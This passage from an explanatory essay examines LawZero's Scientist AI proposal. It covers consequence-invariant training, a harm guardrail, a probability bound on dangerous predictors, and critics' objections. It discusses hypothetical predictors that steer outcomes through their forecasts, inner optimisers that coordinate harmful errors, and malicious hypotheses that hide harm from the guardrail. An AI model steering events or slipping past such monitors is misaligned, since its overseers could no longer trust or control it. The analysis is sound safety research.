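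### A single target

Training aims at the posterior, Pₙ. The paper requires a loss J that is zero for Pₙ and greater than zero for any other predictor Q:

J(Q) = 0 only if Q = Pₙ

Ordinary training doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't determine the predictor's answers to questions outside the training data. The new loss would have to cover every question in the predictor's range, including questions with no recorded answer. The paper gives no formula for such a loss.

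If the target left some answers open, something other than the evidence would have to determine them. In the earlier bank example, LawZero leaves the choice among the three self-consistent forecasts to the scaffold.

### Consequence invariance

Training is **consequence-invariant** if it never favours a predictor because of the effects its answers would have once deployed. For example, the loss can penalise a predictor whose estimate of a bank's chance of failure differs from the posterior, but it must not reward the predictor because the bank survived or because a published forecast of failure came true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the match to make his prediction come true.

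The rule also applies when developers choose between saved versions of a predictor. They may compare the versions on the fixed data, but not on their accuracy after release. If people later record the effects of the predictor's answers, those records can go into the dataset for a new training run as ordinary evidence.

This rule would be hard to enforce outside the training program. If a company dropped a predictor because customers disliked the effects of its forecasts, and kept a more popular one, it would be selecting predictors for their consequences even if each training run followed the rule.

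The formal definition uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle, σ, pairs each possible world with another, leaves the past unchanged, and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, suppose that red and blue teams are exactly evenly matched and will play tomorrow. One shuffle swaps the teams in everything that happens from then on. If σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled question, the loss must satisfy

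J(Q) = J(σQ)

Each training step must also treat the two alike, so the chance of moving from one predictor to another stays the same when the swap is applied to both predictors. A loss that rewarded predictions for helping the red team win would break this rule, because the swap would turn it into a loss that rewarded predictions for helping the blue team.

The posterior itself passes this test. The data D lie in the past, so shuffling leaves them alone, and shuffling also preserves the prior P₀. Therefore

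Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D) = P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D) = Pₙ(y | x)

A useless predictor that answered 50 per cent to everything would also meet the requirement. A new network with random parameters would almost certainly fail it, because its errors would differ between the teams, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process rather than to the predictor at every moment. They say the property is difficult to check from a system's behaviour, and that the exact relationship between the informal rule and the formal one still needs work.

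### A random walk that follows its forecasts

The paper illustrates the definition with a number z that moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes a probability that the step will be to the right. If the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75, it becomes the true probability, so any forecast in that range is correct.

A predictor could steer z to 10 by publishing 0.75 whenever z is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Starting from 0, z would rise by half a step per move on average and reach 10 in about 20 moves. Training on live scores would encourage this kind of steering, because the logarithmic loss averages 0.56 for a forecast of 0.75 and 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5.

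Consequence invariance excludes steering to 10. The relevant shuffle is a mirror that swaps left with right, and each published forecast q with 1 − q. If b(z) is the amount by which the predictor's forecast at z exceeds one-half, an invariant predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z)

The table applies this to four rules that a predictor might follow.

| Rule | Forecast at −5 | Forecast at 5 | Passes? |
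|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Steer to 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Steer to 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Do not steer | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

The mirror leaves 0 in place, so a pull towards 0 from the left is the mirror image of a pull towards 0 from the right. A predictor could therefore steer towards z = 0 and still pass, even if z = 0 stood for a disaster. Bengio and colleagues point out this limitation. The third rule follows from the same equation, and it passes even if 10 and −10 are both disasters.

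The result also depends on the prior, which in this example gives every possible set of published forecasts the same probability. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the set that steers z to 10, those forecasts would be the honest posterior and would pass the test.

In a variant of the example, z moves around a circle, and a random rotation after deployment makes every starting position equally likely, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular position. Real harms are rarely so symmetrical. A step to the right has an obvious mirror image, but it is much harder to say which harmless future is the equally probable counterpart of a war. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection grows with the number of such counterparts, and that they have not analysed this "critical caveat".

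### Withholding harmful answers

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55 per cent chance that it would, then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing that estimate will lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent (an invented figure), releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would return "noprediction".

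The same predictor gives the answer and estimates its harm, so a harmful answer would get past the guardrail only if the predictor also underestimated the harm. The rule also treats not answering as safe, which it may not be when a doctor asks whether a patient is having a heart attack. The paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose ten answers each add 0.4 to the log-odds of a harm, and the effects accumulate. The total of 4.0 multiplies the odds by about 55, which would raise a 1 per cent risk to 36 per cent, even though every answer stayed below the threshold of 0.5. The safety argument therefore has a second limit, A_safe, for the whole deployment. The argument assumes that an honest predictor behind the guardrail would stay within this limit.

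### The bound

The paper calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. The posterior supplies the odds for this comparison, since a dangerous predictor's own estimates could be wrong. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting predictors into narrow bands by their loss, such as 0.30 to 0.31. In each band, some fraction of the networks with random parameters is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may make dangerous predictors more common within a band, and C_bad is an upper limit on how many times more common they become, in any band and at any point in training. The chance that a trained predictor is dangerous is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band,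 and so also overall.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a thousand. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most 10⁻⁹ × 10³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which is no help because no probability can exceed 1.

The proof is only a few lines long, and the strength of the argument depends on how large the two factors are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor in practice. They suggest training many networks and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would prove little. By the rule used earlier for test questions, showing that fewer than one network in a billion is dangerous would require testing about three billion random networks from the same band and finding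 them all safe.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Suppose this harm requires 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in all, and one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

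Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The mistakes could easily have a common cause. A predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery might approve all 10,000 messages for that reason. If one predictor in a hundred had this misconception, the dangerous fraction would be one in a hundred. Such a predictor would have no goal, but it would be dangerous by the paper's definition if the posterior recognised the harm.

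A geometric argument in an appendix represents the difference between a predictor and the posterior as an arrow in a space with a huge number of dimensions, only a few of which matter for a given harm. If 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter, an arrow pointing in a random direction has on average 1 per cent of its squared length in those 10. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 10 per cent, the paper's formula implies that the fraction of directions that are dangerous is at most about 4 × 10⁻³².

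But a network's errors are correlated, because the same parameters produce all of its answers. A change that affects one answer usually affects the answers to similar questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that harmful errors might not be rare if they lie along directions in which predictors commonly vary.

R_shell also has to be small in every band, including the bands of very accurate predictors. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio asked what evil could come from a randomly initialised network and answered, "Not much, right?" That is true of a typical random network, which can't do anything, but the rare random networks that happen to predict very well would be as capable as trained ones. A reader of the 2025 proposal had raised a similar point by imagining developers who pick parameters at random until a network has a low loss. The reader doubted that anyone would consider this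 safer than ordinary training. If accurate predictors tend to contain planners, as some researchers argue, accurate random networks would tend to contain them too.

### Would training favour them?

The argument for a small C_bad relies on consequence invariance. Because training never rewards harmful effects, it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if being dangerous were correlated with something the training program responds to, such as the size of the gradients. Bengio and colleagues expect any such effect to be small compared with the rarity of dangerous predictors. They don't prove this, but they suggest checking whether gradients and similar quantities can pick out stand-ins for dangerous predictors among predictors with the same loss. If so, C_bad may be large.

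This argument is more convincing for fixed data than for reinforcement learning. The programs that unexpectedly learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma experiment were trained on the results of their own moves, whereas fixed data doesn't include the effects of a predictor's own predictions.

Bengio's claims in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, were stronger than those in the July paper. He said that measures such as adding noise to the training would help to secure the guarantees, but the paper leaves the effect of noise on C_bad as a question for future research.

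The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on C_bad. As computing power grows without limit, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its deployment becomes safe if the posterior's deployment is safe. This result doesn't quantify how safe a predictor is after a finite training time.

### What the argument excludes and assumes

The guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues propose restricting access and filtering out dangerous questions.

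The guarantee also doesn't cover harm from a flawed prior or dataset. If the data contain no evidence that a chemical is toxic, a predictor that approves its release counts as safe. The guarantee doesn't cover questions designed to trick the predictor either, or several predictors that interact, like the two chip companies' oracles.

Within its scope, the argument rests on assumptions that nobody has yet proved or tested.

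| Assumption | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| A program can reliably separate claims from facts | A list of requirements |
| The predictor will learn the intended meaning of "X is true" | Informal arguments and proposed tests |
| With enough training, its answers to the questions people ask will approach the posterior | Assumed |
| The same causal laws hold in the future as in the past | Assumed |
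| An honest predictor behind the guardrail stays within A_safe | Assumed, to be checked for each use |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Informal and geometric arguments |

LawZero is less cautious in its account for general readers, which states that "SAI training does not produce a schemer" (SAI stands for Scientist AI). The theorem supports only the claim that a dangerous predictor is unlikely if both factors are small.

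### Inner optimisers

The paper does not rule out that training could produce an inner optimiser. It argues that an inner optimiser would have to make a coordinated pattern of errors to cause serious harm, and that predictors that do this are rare in every loss band. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make a plan harder to carry out over time.

This is the weakest of the paper's replies. A single objective inside a network could be the common cause of thousands of consistent errors, so an inner optimiser would make them easy to coordinate. The optimiser might not need a memory either, since the same network answers every question and could apply the same rule each time.

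The loss might also penalize these errors very little. Suppose each of the 10,000 critical questions in the chatbot example makes up one trillionth of the training questions, and each wrong answer adds 5 to the loss on that question. Getting all 10,000 wrong would raise the average loss by only 0.00000005. The paper requires training to give substantial weight to safety questions as a group, but the group could be so large that any particular question has almost no effect on the loss.

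The paper also considers whether the posterior might favour a hypothesis that contains a malicious agent. It argues that such a hypothesis would assign a high probability to the agent's harmful acts, so the guardrail would withhold the answer. This works if the hypothesis represents the agent's plans accurately. But in the malign prior scenario described earlier, the beings control what their hypothesis predicts, so they could make it predict that no harm will follow.

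### Forecasts that change events

The reply on performative prediction is stronger. Training never rewards the predictor for making a forecast come true, and the scaffold can select the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted harm. For the imaginary bank, that forecast is 5.9 per cent.

The remaining difficulty is predicting how people will react. Comparing possible forecasts about the bank requires predicting what would happen after each one, but perhaps nobody has ever published such a forecast about a similar bank. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering such questions accurately an open problem. The 2026 paper suggests creating small situations in which a prediction affects the outcome and adding the results to the data. It isn't clear how much a small experiment would reveal about a bank run. The guardrail has the same difficulty, because it has to compare the effects of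 publishing an answer with those of withholding it.

### Knowledge that the predictor doesn't report

Contextualisation makes some progress on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the example of the diamond in the vault, LawZero's predictor would take one form of question about what a person watching the camera would say and another about whether the diamond is there. The statement "the diamond is in the vault" must also help explain other records, such as a guard's notes or a later sale of the diamond.

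The predictor could still learn the wrong meaning of "true". For example, "what a well-informed expert would conclude" would fit nearly all the same records as the correct meaning. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would explain the data less simply. They suggest testing whether the predictor's answers are consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements, but a predictor that imitates a careful expert could pass such tests. They acknowledge that the network may contain knowledge that its answers can't express, and they describe the problem as only partly solved.

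### Objections to the plan

Some of the early criticism no longer applies. The 2025 proposal described a system with no awareness of its own situation, and a reader objected that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself. The predictor in the 2026 version is supposed to model its own published answers, so its safety no longer depends on being unaware of itself.

Another critic argued that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. Data may show that two things occur together without showing which causes the other, or whether something else causes both. One commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects, and that people's descriptions of causes are usually right. The critic answered that merely collecting human ideas about causes wouldn't make a system a scientist.

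The objection seems too strong, since the predictor's data can include experiments that people have done, and astronomers worked out the laws of planetary motion by observation alone. A new question may still need a new experiment. The scaffold could arrange one and give the predictor the result, but training the predictor to choose actions by their results would break consequence invariance. Nobody has measured how much ability the predictor would lose without this training.

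A predictor without agency may also need more computing power to match the ability of one with agency. The extra computing power might make inner agency more likely, which would offset some of the benefit.

According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, critics also worry that LawZero's approach would be less technically solid in practice, and that it may arrive too late because the leading systems are advancing so quickly. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a predictor on the scale of those systems would cost billions. Bengio replied that his method can use the same kinds of network and raw data as existing models, so he doesn't expect training to cost much more. He also wants to release a rough early version as a guardrail instead of waiting for the complete design.

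He told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to such a version, because it wouldn't meet all the conditions. One likely shortcut is to fine-tune an existing language model, but the 2026 paper specifies that the predictor should not start from one. R_shell describes networks with random parameters. A language model has already learned to imitate people with goals, so the fraction of dangerous predictors among fine-tuned language models could be much higher.

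The paper reports no implementation or experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero plans to test each component at increasing scale. As of December 2026, no trained predictor that meets the paper's conditions seems to have appeared, and neither does any independent review of the paper's theorem. Even without the guarantee, an early version could be a useful guardrail if it made different mistakes from the agents it monitored. Developers would have to show this with the tests and audits described in the previous section.
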